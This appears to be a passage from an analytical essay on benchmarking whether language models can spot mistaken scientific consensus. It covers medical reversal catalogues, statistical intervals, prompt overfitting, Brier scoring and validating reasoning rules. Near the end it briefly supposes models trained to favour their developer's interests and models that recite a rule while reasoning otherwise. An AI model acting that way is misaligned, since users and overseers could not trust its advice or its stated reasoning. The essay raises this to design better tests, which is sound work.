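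The scores suggest that models rely heavily on memory. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, models answered 88 to 100 percent of questions correctly when the medical reversal was long settled, but between 61 and 90 percent when it was recent. If good judgment explained the correct answers, the age of the reversal should matter much less, although the recent questions may have been harder. A likely reason for the gap is that the longer ago experts changed their minds, the more text repeats the new view. Vladika and colleagues found that older Cochrane reviews appear more often than newer ones in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public.

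Failures are more informative, because the models that Polzak and colleagues tested were given the studies and had probably been trained on some of the reviews. If a model accepts weak trials under those conditions, there is little reason to expect it to be more sceptical when the outcome is unknown. The same applies to a model that drops a correct answer because of one unsupported sentence. Such results can show that a particular model, with a particular prompt, lacks a skill it would need to flag a bad consensus. Models might still learn that skill, since training led to improvement in the work of Igoe and colleagues.

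A tester could measure the skill without any help from memory by inventing the evidence. Each case would describe a made-up drug, with trials that are either strong or weak and an expert panel that either endorses the drug or does not. After collecting the model's probabilities that the drugs work, the tester would fit

log odds = *a* + *bE* + *cX*

where *E* is 1 if the trials are strong and 0 if they are weak, and *X* is 1 if the panel endorses the drug and 0 if it does not. The number *b* then measures how much the model responds to the evidence, and *c* how much it responds to the experts. If every case states that the panel saw only the trials described, *c* should be small. A model with a large *c* and a small *b* would be of no use for finding expert errors, however well it answered questions about past ones.

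A good result would show that the model can weigh evidence someone else has gathered and summarised. It would not show foresight, because a made-up drug has no real experts who later change their minds.

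## How many reversals are there to test on?

A test of foresight needs beliefs that experts later gave up, and enough of them that a high score is unlikely to be luck. Surveys of leading medical journals list more than 500 practices that failed when researchers tested them, but most are unsuitable for testing AI judgment. Many never had the support of most experts, and nearly all the results came out before developers trained today's best models.

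### What counts as a reversal?

The ulcer case is a change of theory, because doctors changed their view of what causes the disease. No systematic catalogue of such changes seems to exist, so a tester has to collect them from well-known stories. Medical researchers have mostly counted overturned practices instead. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) defines a medical reversal as a practice that randomised trials have found no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. One of its examples is the thigh-length compression stocking, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10.0 percent of those assigned to wear the stockings and 10.5 percent of the others. This result was evidence against using the stockings,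 but it did not change the theory of blood clots.

Experts may also drop a recommendation without explanation. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 619 recommendations of the strongest class from 11 American cardiology guidelines and looked for each one in the guideline's next version. They could not find 67. A committee might omit a treatment because its members no longer trust it, or because every cardiologist already uses it. An omission is a consensus reversal only if evidence led experts to reject the advice.

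Sometimes a belief survives in a weaker form. *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 studies that reported an effective treatment and had more than 1,000 citations each. Later studies of similar or better quality contradicted seven of them and found smaller effects for another seven. In the second group, experts had no reason to reject the treatment, but a model that judged the evidence to be weaker than they did would have been right. The tester should decide before the test whether such cases count as reversals.

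*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) used a much stricter definition. It counted a reversal only if a medical society recommended a practice, later recommended against it, and put nothing in its place. The ulcer case would not count, because antibiotics replaced long-term acid suppression. The paper found 11 reversals among 129 guideline topics that had more than one version between 1990 and 2019. Two of the 11 concern the same drug for alcoholic hepatitis, one from an American society and one from a European society, and a third cited no new evidence.

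Changed verdicts in Cochrane reviews are far more common. The 512 that Vladika and colleagues used came from 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. Of the 512, 115 went from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round, which can be worked out from the paper's totals. The old verdict was "supported" or "refuted" for 275 questions and "not enough information" for the other 237. The new verdict was "not enough information" for 160. Since every verdict changed, all 160 must have come from the 275, which leaves 115.

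| | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited studies (Ioannidis) | Contradicted: 7 of 45 (16%) | Contradicted or exaggerated: 14 of 45 (31%) |
| Cardiology recommendations (Neuman and colleagues) | Downgraded or reversed: 57 of 619 (9%) | Downgraded, reversed or omitted: 124 of 619 (20%) |
| Cochrane verdicts (Vladika and colleagues) | Flipped: 115 of 1,535 (7%) | Any change: 512 of 1,535 (33%) |

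### Why the catalogues do not show how often experts are wrong

The best-known figure comes from *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013). The team read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested an established one. The practice was no better than a lesser alternative in 146 of these (40 percent) and better in 138 (38 percent). The rest were inconclusive.

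Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013), a news summary, turned this into a claim that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective. The survey can't support that claim, because researchers don't choose practices at random and mostly test a practice because someone doubts it. Trials are expensive, and no ethics committee would let researchers withhold a treatment that everyone has good reason to trust, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes.

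Suppose, for example, that doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. Researchers test 50 of the 100 that don't work, because doubts about them have spread, and 75 of the 900 that do. Then 50 of the 125 tests, or 40 percent, end in a reversal, although only 10 percent of all practices don't work. If doctors instead protect their weakest practices from trials, the share of tests that end in a reversal could be lower than the share of all practices that don't work.

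The rate also varies between surveys. Herrera-Perez and colleagues extended the work to later years of the first journal and to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* for 2003 to 2017, counting only randomised trials. Of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, they listed 396, or 24 percent, as reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 of 495, or 13 percent, for leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

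The cardiology figure of 9 percent has a better denominator, because Neuman and colleagues followed every top-class recommendation in the guidelines they studied, whether or not anyone had doubted it. But they compared only two versions of each guideline, and any error the guideline committee missed would count as a recommendation that held up.

### How many catalogued reversals were mistaken consensuses?

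Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside trials, even if its use was not widespread. This is a much weaker standard than endorsement by most experts. The paper itself summarises 20 of the reversals, and only seven of those summaries name a guideline or an official body that had recommended the practice. One of the other 13 is the use of fitness trackers for long-term weight loss, which was popular but hardly a settled expert view.

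Many of the reversals are also unconfirmed. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. Of the 64 cancer reversals, reviews confirmed only 20.

One of the 20 summarised cases is regular mammograms for women in their forties. In a trial of about 161,000 women, the risk of dying from breast cancer was 17 percent lower in the group offered screening, with a confidence interval from 34 percent lower to 4 percent higher. That result is compatible with a useful benefit. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended mammograms every two years from age 40. A tester who used this catalogue as the answer key would mark a model wrong for agreeing with that advice.

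Outside medicine, the largest lists cover psychology and other social sciences. Volunteers for FORRT's *Replications & Reversals* have gathered more than 600 effects from 22 disciplines. *The Replication Database* (2024) pairs 1,239 original findings with attempts to repeat them. These entries are findings from particular studies, and a failed attempt to repeat one does not show that most experts had believed it. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals across Social Sciences* (2023) also uses "reversal" differently, to mean a repeat that finds the opposite effect. A tester could search these lists for mistaken consensuses, but would have to check what experts believed in each case.

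### What ten cases can show

Suppose a model flags eight of ten consensuses that later fell. Its true catch rate, the share it would flag over a very large number of similar cases, could be far from 80 percent. The simplest 95 percent interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 55 to 105 percent, which includes impossible values above 100 percent.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

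(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model catches eight errors in ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 49 to 94 percent, so it might catch nearly all such errors or only about half. For 80 catches in 100 cases, the interval is about 71 to 87 percent. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 250 cases.

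Small surveys of medical practice have the same problem. *In the Literature* (2013) describes an earlier count of 16 reversals in 35 tests, or 46 percent, from a single year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Wilson interval runs from 30 to 62 percent, which includes the later ten-year figure of 40 percent.

### One flaw behind many errors

These intervals treat each case as a separate trial of the model's judgment, but mistaken beliefs often have a common cause. In the study by Ioannidis, later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 findings from non-randomised studies, compared with 9 of the 39 from randomised trials. A well-known weakness of non-randomised studies is that people who choose to take a vitamin or a hormone may already be healthier than those who don't. A model that had learned to look for this weakness might catch many errors, and the tester would count one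 insight many times. Vitamins, supplements and foods account for 53 of the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues list.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give equally precise results:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of cases that share a cause, and *ρ* is how closely the model's results agree within such a group. If *ρ* is 0, whether the model catches one error doesn't help predict whether it catches the others. If *ρ* is 1, the model catches either every error in a group or none.

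If 100 reversals fall into 20 groups of five and *ρ* is 0.5, the effective number is 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33. Catching 80 of them would then give an interval of about 64 to 90 percent, instead of 71 to 87 percent. If *ρ* were 1, the effective number would be 20, and the interval would be 58 to 92 percent.

A large collection can therefore contain fewer independent cases than its size implies. The 1,709 revisions that Zeng and colleagues collected come from only 308 guideline updates, so they calculated their margins of error by update. Splitting a famous case into several questions also adds little independent evidence. A tester could write ten questions about ulcers, but a model that named infection as a likely cause would probably get most of them right.

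A tester can estimate *ρ* from the results, but only if the cases are sorted into groups. The tester should sort them before the model answers, because it is easy to find a common cause for almost any set of errors afterward.

### How many cases are left for a given model?

The two journal surveys cover articles from 2001 to 2017, so today's leading models have probably learned many of the results. Talkie's training text ends in 1930, before many of the practices existed. Doctors began using hormone therapy for menopause in the 1940s, for example, and pulmonary artery catheters in the 1970s. The yearly series of models that starts in 1999 has suitable dates, but its models are too weak to assess a clinical trial.

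A capable model can therefore be tested only on reversals that have not happened yet. In the survey by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, the three journals published about 36 reversals a year in total. Suppose reviews confirm about half of future reversals, and a guideline or official body had backed the overturned practice in about a third of those, as in the 20 printed summaries. Six or seven usable cases would then remain each year, and a tester would need about 15 years to collect 100. Including more journals would shorten the wait. The one-third figure rests on 20 examples that the researchers chose for variety, so the true figure could easily be twice as high or half as high.

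Missing text removes further cases. Zeng and colleagues identified 1,266 guideline updates but had usable full text of both versions for only 379, or 30 percent. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports an automated attempt to save the official web pages behind its 87 medical changes, which succeeded for 39. Testing for expert error requires both the recommendation and the studies behind it, and many old journals are harder to obtain than a recent guideline.

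Newer collections are larger mainly because they include milder changes, such as a different dose or a wider group of patients. These collections can show whether a model keeps up with medicine, but few of their entries show that experts had been wrong.

### How repeated testing uses up the cases

Testers usually try a prompt, look at the score, change the wording and try again. Each attempt is another chance for a lucky result, so the best score will overstate how well the model would do on new cases. Researchers in finance call this backtest overfitting. It happens when analysts try many trading rules on the same past prices and report the most profitable one.

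*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates the size of the effect using the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary. An analyst who tries 45 unrelated, worthless strategies on five years of data should expect the best one to show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1, which many investors would find attractive. Its expected ratio on new data is zero.

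The same thing can happen in a test of expert error. Suppose a tester uses ten consensuses, half of which later fell, and a model that only guesses. A single prompt has a 5 percent chance of getting at least eight right. If the tester tries 20 prompts and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets eight or more right is 68 percent. Similar prompts produce similar answers, so the real figure would be lower. With 100 cases, the chance that a guessing model gets at least 80 right is less than one in a billion for each prompt, so even 20 prompts would be very unlikely to produce such a score.

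The usual remedy is to set some cases aside, adjust the prompt on the rest, and run the final test once. This works badly with ten cases. If the tester sets aside five and the model gets all five right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy still runs from 57 to 100 percent. Related cases also have to stay in the same group, or the tester will adjust the prompt on one case and then test it on a near copy. Zeng and colleagues kept all the revisions of each guideline in the same part of their data. For expert errors, the tester should also keep together cases that share a flawed method.

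Setting cases aside protects them only while they stay secret. Once a catalogue is public, developers may train new models on it, and other researchers may adjust their methods to it. Tayebi Arasteh, for example, used reversals from the 2019 catalogue by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. A tester should therefore report how many prompts and models they tried before the final result, and keep some cases unpublished.

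### Many small reversals or a few famous ones?

Using many small reversals solves several of these problems. A tester can select them by a fixed rule, such as every trial of an established practice in certain journals, instead of relying on stories that became famous because the dissenter won. The same rule also supplies control cases. Prasad and colleagues found nearly as many practices that passed their test as failed it, all from the same journal and years. With hundreds of cases, the tester can also set some aside and still have enough to work with.

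However, small reversals may test a different skill. Many involve a treatment that sounded plausible and did nothing, and a model could catch a good share of these just by being pessimistic about treatments. A model might also do fairly well by looking only at the type of evidence behind each recommendation, without finding a flaw in any study. Neuman and colleagues found that the next guideline kept 90.5 percent of the recommendations that rested on several randomised trials, but only 73.7 percent of those that rested on opinion.

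Recognising that a whole field has the wrong theory of a disease probably takes more than predicting that a treatment will fail. A model might be good at predicting failed trials of stockings and supplements and still rate the acid theory of ulcers as correct. A high score on small reversals would therefore be good evidence of a model's judgment in disputes over whether a treatment works, but much weaker evidence of its judgment in disputes over theory.

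Even so, small reversals are the better basis for a score, because a poor model could match a good one by luck on only ten famous cases. The famous cases are more useful for checking a model's reasoning. For example, a tester could read the model's assessment of the 1954 biopsy study and see whether it identified the stain as the wrong one for finding bacteria.

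## How should a model's warnings be scored?

A model that doubts everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of reversals. Adding control cases solves this only if they look like the reversals. The claim that the heart pumps blood would be a poor control, because nobody disputed it in 1980 and a model could pass just by noticing that. A good control resembles the ulcer case as it looked at the time, with a qualified dissenter who had some published support, and something the accepted view did not yet explain.

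### Dissenters who turned out to be wrong

Peter Duesberg was a dissenter with stronger credentials than Barry Marshall, who was a trainee when he took up the bacterial theory. *Prof. Peter Duesberg* (Hehlmann, 2026) recounts that Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley, helped discover cancer-causing genes in viruses in 1970 and joined the US National Academy of Sciences in 1986. In 1987 he argued that HIV was not sufficient to cause AIDS and had not been shown to be necessary. According to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* (Smith, 2024), his professional position gave the claim immediate credibility. Researchers were still unsure how the virus caused the disease, and Duesberg objected that it had not met Koch's postulates, the conditions Marshall had tried to meet by drinking a culture of the bacterium.

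The best evidence against Duesberg came from people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly. He accepted them as the best test case, according to AIDSTruth's *Science Magazine Special News Report*, which summarises a 1994 investigation by the journal *Science*. *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population* (Darby, Ewart and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,278 British males with haemophilia, 1,227 of whom had caught HIV from blood products. Among patients with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 of those not known to be infected died each year, while the rate among the infected reached 81 in 1,000 by 1991–92. Across all severities, 403 infected patients died between 1985 and 1992, compared with the 60 deaths expected if they had died at the same rates as patients not known to be infected.

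The blood products themselves don't explain the difference. Patients with milder haemophilia had received much less of them, yet infection raised their death rate by a similar amount. Duesberg also blamed AZT, an early AIDS drug, but the extra deaths were rising before these patients began using it widely in about 1989. A model with a 1987 cutoff could reasonably have given Duesberg's claim a small chance of being right, but one with a cutoff at the end of 1995 should have put that chance close to zero.

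Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, was another impressive dissenter. In 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 terminal cancer patients given vitamin C lived four times as long as 1,000 patients who did not receive it. *Vitamin C and Cancer* (Cabanillas, 2010) describes the flaw that William DeWys found. Cameron and Pauling measured survival from the day doctors declared a patient terminal, and doctors had done this sooner after diagnosis for the vitamin C patients. If two patients both die 12 months after diagnosis, but doctors declare one terminal after 8 months and the other after 11, the first appears to survive four times as long.

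Cameron and Pauling met resistance, as Marshall did. According to *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, the US National Institutes of Health rejected all their applications to fund randomised trials. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic then ran two. The first, *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (Creagan, Moertel and colleagues, 1979), compared 60 patients on vitamin C with 63 on a placebo and found almost identical survival. Pauling replied that earlier chemotherapy had weakened the patients' immune systems. The second, *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985), enrolled 100 patients who had not had chemotherapy and again found no benefit.

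A tester has to word this control narrowly, because the Mayo patients swallowed their vitamin C, whereas Cameron's had first received it by injection. "High-dose oral vitamin C does not prolong life in advanced cancer" is a fair control. The broader claim that vitamin C has no place in cancer treatment is still in dispute. In *A randomized trial of pharmacological ascorbate, gemcitabine, and nab-paclitaxel* (2024), patients with advanced pancreatic cancer lived a median of 16 months on chemotherapy plus intravenous vitamin C and 8.3 months on chemotherapy alone. Only 34 patients received their assigned treatment, and the review *Clinical benefits and risks of high-dose intravenous vitamin C* calls the finding exploratory.

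Cold fusion, the 1989 claim that a tabletop experiment had produced nuclear fusion, is a weaker match for the ulcer case. Other scientists discredited it within months, as Ball notes in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, so a model's cutoff would have to fall within that short period. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that several laboratories tried again and found no sign of the effect.

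### Why most warnings can be wrong

A model's hit rate is the share of mistaken consensuses it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound ones it flags. But an official who receives a warning mainly wants to know what share of the model's warnings are right.

Suppose that 5 percent of 1,000 consensus views are wrong, and that a model flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong views and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30 percent, are right. If *b* is the base rate (the share of all views that are wrong), *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

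share of warnings that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table shows how this share changes when the hit rate stays at 80 percent.

| Share of views that are wrong | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 10% | False alarm rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 7% | 4% |
| 5% | 81% | 30% | 17% |
| 20% | 95% | 67% | 50% |

Nobody knows the true base rate. Neuman and colleagues found that 9 percent of cardiology recommendations were downgraded or reversed. If that were the base rate, 44 percent of the model's warnings would be right.

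Even warnings that are usually wrong can be useful. In the example, a flagged view is about six times as likely to be wrong as the average view, and specialists could find 40 of the 50 errors by checking the 135 flagged views instead of all 1,000.

However, the share of warnings that are correct in a test can be very misleading. With 50 reversals and 50 controls, the same model would give 40 correct warnings and 5 false ones, so 89 percent of its warnings would be correct. The tester should instead measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate, then put them into the formula with a realistic base rate.

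Hard controls such as HIV will probably produce more false alarms than ordinary textbook claims, so a tester also needs a random sample of ordinary claims. Some of these may be undiscovered errors. If 5 percent of the sample were, the model above would appear to have a false alarm rate of 13.5 percent instead of 10. The sample also has to be large, since a model with no false alarms in 20 controls could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent.

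Programs that check scientific papers for mistakes show how much these measures can differ. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that caught 67 of 68 planted errors. But when a language model judged the program's top findings on real papers, it rated only 14 percent correct, 60 percent wrong and the rest uncertain. The gap also reflects the difficulty of the checks, since the planted errors were fake citations and broken cross-references, while many of the false alarms came from harder checks on whether cited papers existed.

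Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) got almost the opposite result in *To Err Is Human*, using a checker based on GPT-5. It caught only 60 percent of 90 planted errors, but human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in published AI papers, or 83 percent. The checker looked for slips in formulas, tables and text, and found an average of 4.7 per paper. Mistaken consensuses are presumably much rarer, so a smaller share of a model's warnings about them would be correct, even with the same hit rate and false alarm rate.

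Another benchmark, *FLAWS* (2025), pairs papers with 713 planted errors that undermine a main claim. GPT-5 found 39.1 percent of them when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. Since every paper contains a planted error, the result does not show how often the model would report an error in a sound paper.

### Scoring a probability

If the model gives a probability, the tester can use the Brier score, the same squared error that El Lahib and colleagues used to grade forecasts:

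Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the model's probability that the consensus is wrong, and *o* is 1 if the consensus later fell and 0 if it held. The tester averages the score over all cases, and lower is better.

Suppose one model gives a consensus a 30 percent chance of being wrong, another gives it 90 percent, and the consensus turns out to be wrong. The first model scores 0.49 and the second 0.01, where lower is better. But a single case is weak evidence of which model judged better. If 30 of 100 views with equally good evidence turn out to be wrong, 30 percent was the better estimate for each of them.

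| Answer given for all 100 views | Score when a view fell | Score when a view held | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If a share *q* of such views is wrong, a model that always answers *p* can expect an average score of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. So "30 percent likely to be wrong" was the best available answer for all 100 views, including the 30 that proved wrong. Similarly, a model with a 1975 cutoff that gave bacteria a modest chance of causing most ulcers would have scored poorly on that question, even though its answer fitted the evidence at the time.

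A low Brier score can be easy to get when errors are rare. If 5 percent of views are wrong, a model that answers 5 percent every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing one view from another. The model in the earlier example would improve that score by about a fifth, to 0.038, if it gave each flagged view a 30 percent chance of being wrong and every other view 1 percent. If it gave the same flagged views 90 percent instead, that probability would be far too high, and its score would worsen to 0.087, almost twice that of the constant answer.

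A test with equal numbers of reversals and controls would also penalise a model for assuming, correctly, that most consensus views are sound. The tester can correct for this by giving the reversals a share of the total weight that seems realistic, such as 5 percent.

### Credit for early warnings

A warning should score higher if it comes before the decisive evidence. Most specialists still accepted the acid theory of ulcers in 1984, so a warning against it then would deserve more credit than a first warning in 1995, which would have repeated official American advice from 1994. The tester should set the date of the decisive evidence before seeing the model's answers, using a fixed rule such as the date of the first randomised trial that later guidelines cite.

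Rewarding early warnings alone would again favour a model that always disagrees, because it would have doubted the acid theory from the start. It is better to ask the same question at several cutoffs and include controls. The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that the accepted view is wrong or leaves out a main cause.

| | Ulcers: 1975, 1984, 1990 | HIV: 1987, 1991, 1995 | Average Brier score |
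|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the evidence | 30%, 60%, 90% | 20%, 10%, 1% | 0.12 |
| Model that always doubts | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.26 |

The model that always doubts would score better on ulcers alone, with 0.16 against 0.22. The HIV control shows that its early doubt did not depend on the evidence.

### Comparing the model with simpler methods

A model deserves little credit for a warning that people could have got more easily without it. For example, they could simply flag any view that a member of the US National Academy of Sciences publicly disputes. That rule would have raised false alarms about vitamin C in 1976 and HIV in 1987, and missed the ulcer error in 1984, since neither Warren nor Marshall was a member. A model that judges dissenters by their prestige would make the same mistakes.

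A stronger baseline is the judgment of informed dissenters at the time. A model that questioned the cholesterol advice in 1980, for example, would have added nothing to the doubts of the US Food and Nutrition Board. A tester could collect the published objections to each view and have people who don't know the outcome turn them into probabilities. The model would then have to beat those probabilities on the same cases.

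For treatments, the obvious baseline is a program that pools the published trials and flags any advice they contradict. This program would have been right about streptokinase in the early 1980s and wrong about magnesium in 1990. A model that also detected that unfavourable results were missing among the small magnesium trials would have done better.

Cases where the model and the baseline disagree are the most informative. Suppose they give the same verdict on 170 of 200 cases, and the model is right on 20 of the other 30. Even if the two were equally skilled, one or the other would be right on at least 20 of those 30 about one time in ten.

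### Right warnings for wrong reasons

The tester should grade a model's reasons separately from its probability, because a model can be right for a bad reason. A model with only the knowledge available in 1980 might correctly flag the acid theory of ulcers because it thinks food allergies cause most of them. Doctors who followed its reasoning would look in the wrong place. A model could also side with the experts on vitamin C because Pauling was a chemist, not a doctor. A better reason would be that the study's two groups were not comparable.

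A grader who knows that bacteria cause ulcers will probably find arguments for bacteria more convincing. To reduce this bias, the tester could use little-known cases, change the names of diseases and drugs, and recruit statisticians or doctors from other fields as graders. The tester could also ask the graders to guess the outcome from a short description of the case before they read any argument. If they mostly guess right, the disguise has probably failed. A current language model would be a poor substitute for these graders, because it learned many of the outcomes in training.

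The graders could then answer a few specific questions about each argument:

- Did the studies it cites exist by the cutoff date, and did they find what the model reports?
- Is the flaw it describes real, and serious enough to weaken the conclusion?
- Does the model hold the rival theory to the same standard?

An objection that Palmer's 1954 biopsy study used the wrong stain would score well on the first two questions, but a general complaint that doctors are often wrong would fail the second.

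Graders will find it harder to agree on whether a flaw is serious than on whether it exists. In a study by Bianchi and colleagues, human reviewers confirmed 263 mistakes. The checker had marked 76 of these as potentially substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. At least two people should therefore grade each argument independently.

The tester can also check whether the graders are responding to evidence or to good writing. The model would write the strongest case it could for and against each consensus, at the same length, and the graders would score both without knowing which side the model believed. If they score the side that proved correct no higher than the other, a persuasive argument from this model is not a reason to believe its conclusion.

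### The costs of both kinds of error

A missed error can leave harmful advice in place, such as the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, a position that Gilbert and colleagues linked to tens of thousands of infant deaths. A false alarm can do harm on a similar scale if people act on it. In 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV causes AIDS and invited Duesberg and other dissenters to debate the question with HIV scientists. His government was slow to provide AIDS drugs. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate that a feasible treatment programme would have saved more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005. Some 35,000 babies were also born with HIV because the country had no programme to prevent mothers from passing it on.

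The Brier score ignores these stakes, so an official needs a further calculation. If *G* is the gain from acting on a correct warning and *L* is the loss from acting on a false one, then acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

In the example of 1,000 views, 40 of the 135 warnings are correct and 95 are false alarms. Acting on all of them does more good than harm only if the harm from a false alarm is less than about 42 percent of the benefit from a correct warning (40/95).

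The threshold depends on what the official does with the warning. If wrongly dropping a treatment does as much harm as rightly dropping it does good, the official needs a probability above 50 percent, so a 30 percent warning is not enough. If the official orders a review that costs a twentieth of what finding a real error would gain, the threshold is about 5 percent. A small chance that Duesberg was right could therefore have justified studying patients with haemophilia in 1987, but not delaying AIDS drugs in 2000.

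## Would success on past errors justify trusting a newer model?

A good record on past errors would be evidence about how a model reasoned, and developers could make newer models reason the same way. Carl Shulman made this argument in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He wants researchers to test a set of reasoning rules on hard questions whose answers people now know, then apply the same rules to open questions.

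### Testing the rules

A rule is an instruction in plain language, and a person or another model can check whether an answer follows it. Shulman's examples include asking whether you would judge an argument the same way if it favoured the other political side, and choosing the method of analysis before looking at the data. Researchers would measure how each rule changes a model's accuracy on answerable questions and keep the rules that improve it. His most ambitious check is whether a model with the knowledge of 1900 could have used those rules to forecast quantum mechanics.

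Shulman cites scientific publishing as evidence that one rule can make a large difference. He estimates that about half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which editors accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Shulman says these studies have held up about as often as their statistics would lead one to expect.

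He wants the rules to be few and simple, because a long enough rulebook could contain the answers. Even a short list allows the same kind of luck as trying many prompts. Ten optional rules can form 1,024 different sets (2¹⁰). If the rules are worthless and the model only guesses, on average one of those sets will get ten out of ten yes-or-no cases right.

Shulman would also train a model to argue for false conclusions while obeying the rules. If it often succeeds, the rules are too weak. This check matters for newer models because a developer might train them to favour its own interests. Shulman's example is ChatGPT recommending regulation that suits its developer. A good record on ulcers would do little to rule this out, since no AI company had a stake in the answer.

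The main limit, which Shulman himself raises, is that there is only one history. A program can learn from millions of games of Go, but major discoveries are few and connected. Training a model to give the right answer about quantum mechanics also makes it more likely to expect nuclear weapons, so nuclear weapons can no longer serve as an independent test. Similarly, a model trained on the ulcer case would be more likely to get the right answer about any other disease that turned out to be caused by an infection. Developers could instead train the general skill on many mostly independent questions, such as what will happen to each of a million workers next year, and save the big historical questions for the final test.

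Rules that sound sensible can also make a model's forecasts worse. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations of a plain forecasting request on four models from 2024. The 100 questions were about events after the models' cutoffs. In the main analysis, no variation clearly improved accuracy, though asking first how often similar events happen came with a small gain. Two variations made the forecasts clearly worse. One of them, an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, raised the average squared error by 0.03, from a typical level of about 0.22.

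The team then combined the most promising instructions and tried them on the same questions. Reusing the questions should have favoured the combinations, but again none produced a clear gain. A series of steps written by expert human forecasters made the forecasts worse.

### From older models to newer ones

The tested model will usually be older or weaker than the one people want to trust, and the same rules may affect the two differently. A tester can check for this by comparing each model's accuracy with and without the rules across a series of models. If the gain holds steady or grows as the models become more capable, the tester can reasonably expect a gain in the next one. If the gain shrinks, the rules may have stopped working, or the stronger models may already reason that way without instructions.

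*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these explanations to measure how much 29 open models gain from an instruction to reason step by step. In one comparison condition, the researchers write the opening of the model's answer and stop the model after at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. They also average each model's gain over 24 prompt templates, because small changes in wording affect accuracy.

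A series like this would be hard to build for expert errors. Vintage models perform poorly at reading science, and the training data of capable models already includes the famous outcomes, so capable models would have to be tested on cases from after their cutoffs. Finnveden adds in a Forethought post that researchers should verify that each model uses the strategy they gave it. A model could recite a rule and still reach its answer some other way.

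Another difficulty is that many reversals needed a new experiment, so no reader could have known the answer. Scoring probabilities partly solves this, because a model can score well by giving a moderate chance of error where the evidence was thin. But doing well in this way justifies only limited trust. An official could use the model's estimates to decide which studies to fund, but could not know from them what those studies will find.

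### What experts leave out of print

Some of what experts know never reaches the journals. In *Rejecting knowledge claims*, the sociologist Harry Collins studied this among physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. In late 2010 a university physicist sent him a published paper arguing that the main detectors could not work because their light travels through a vacuum. Collins sent it to a dozen specialists. Ten replied, and none of them planned to study it further, although one called it "professionally done".

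Only one of the ten said he could dismiss the paper on technical grounds alone. Others mentioned that the author mostly cited himself and a few obscure journals, or that physicists had long ago stopped taking attacks on relativity seriously. Eight had never heard of the journal. In 2016 physicists announced that detectors of this kind had found the waves, so the specialists lost nothing by ignoring the paper.

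An outsider would struggle to make the same judgment. An unfamiliar journal is a warning sign only to someone who knows which journals a physicist should recognize, and physicists learn this largely by talking to colleagues. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that language models can't learn it the same way because those conversations are missing from their training text.

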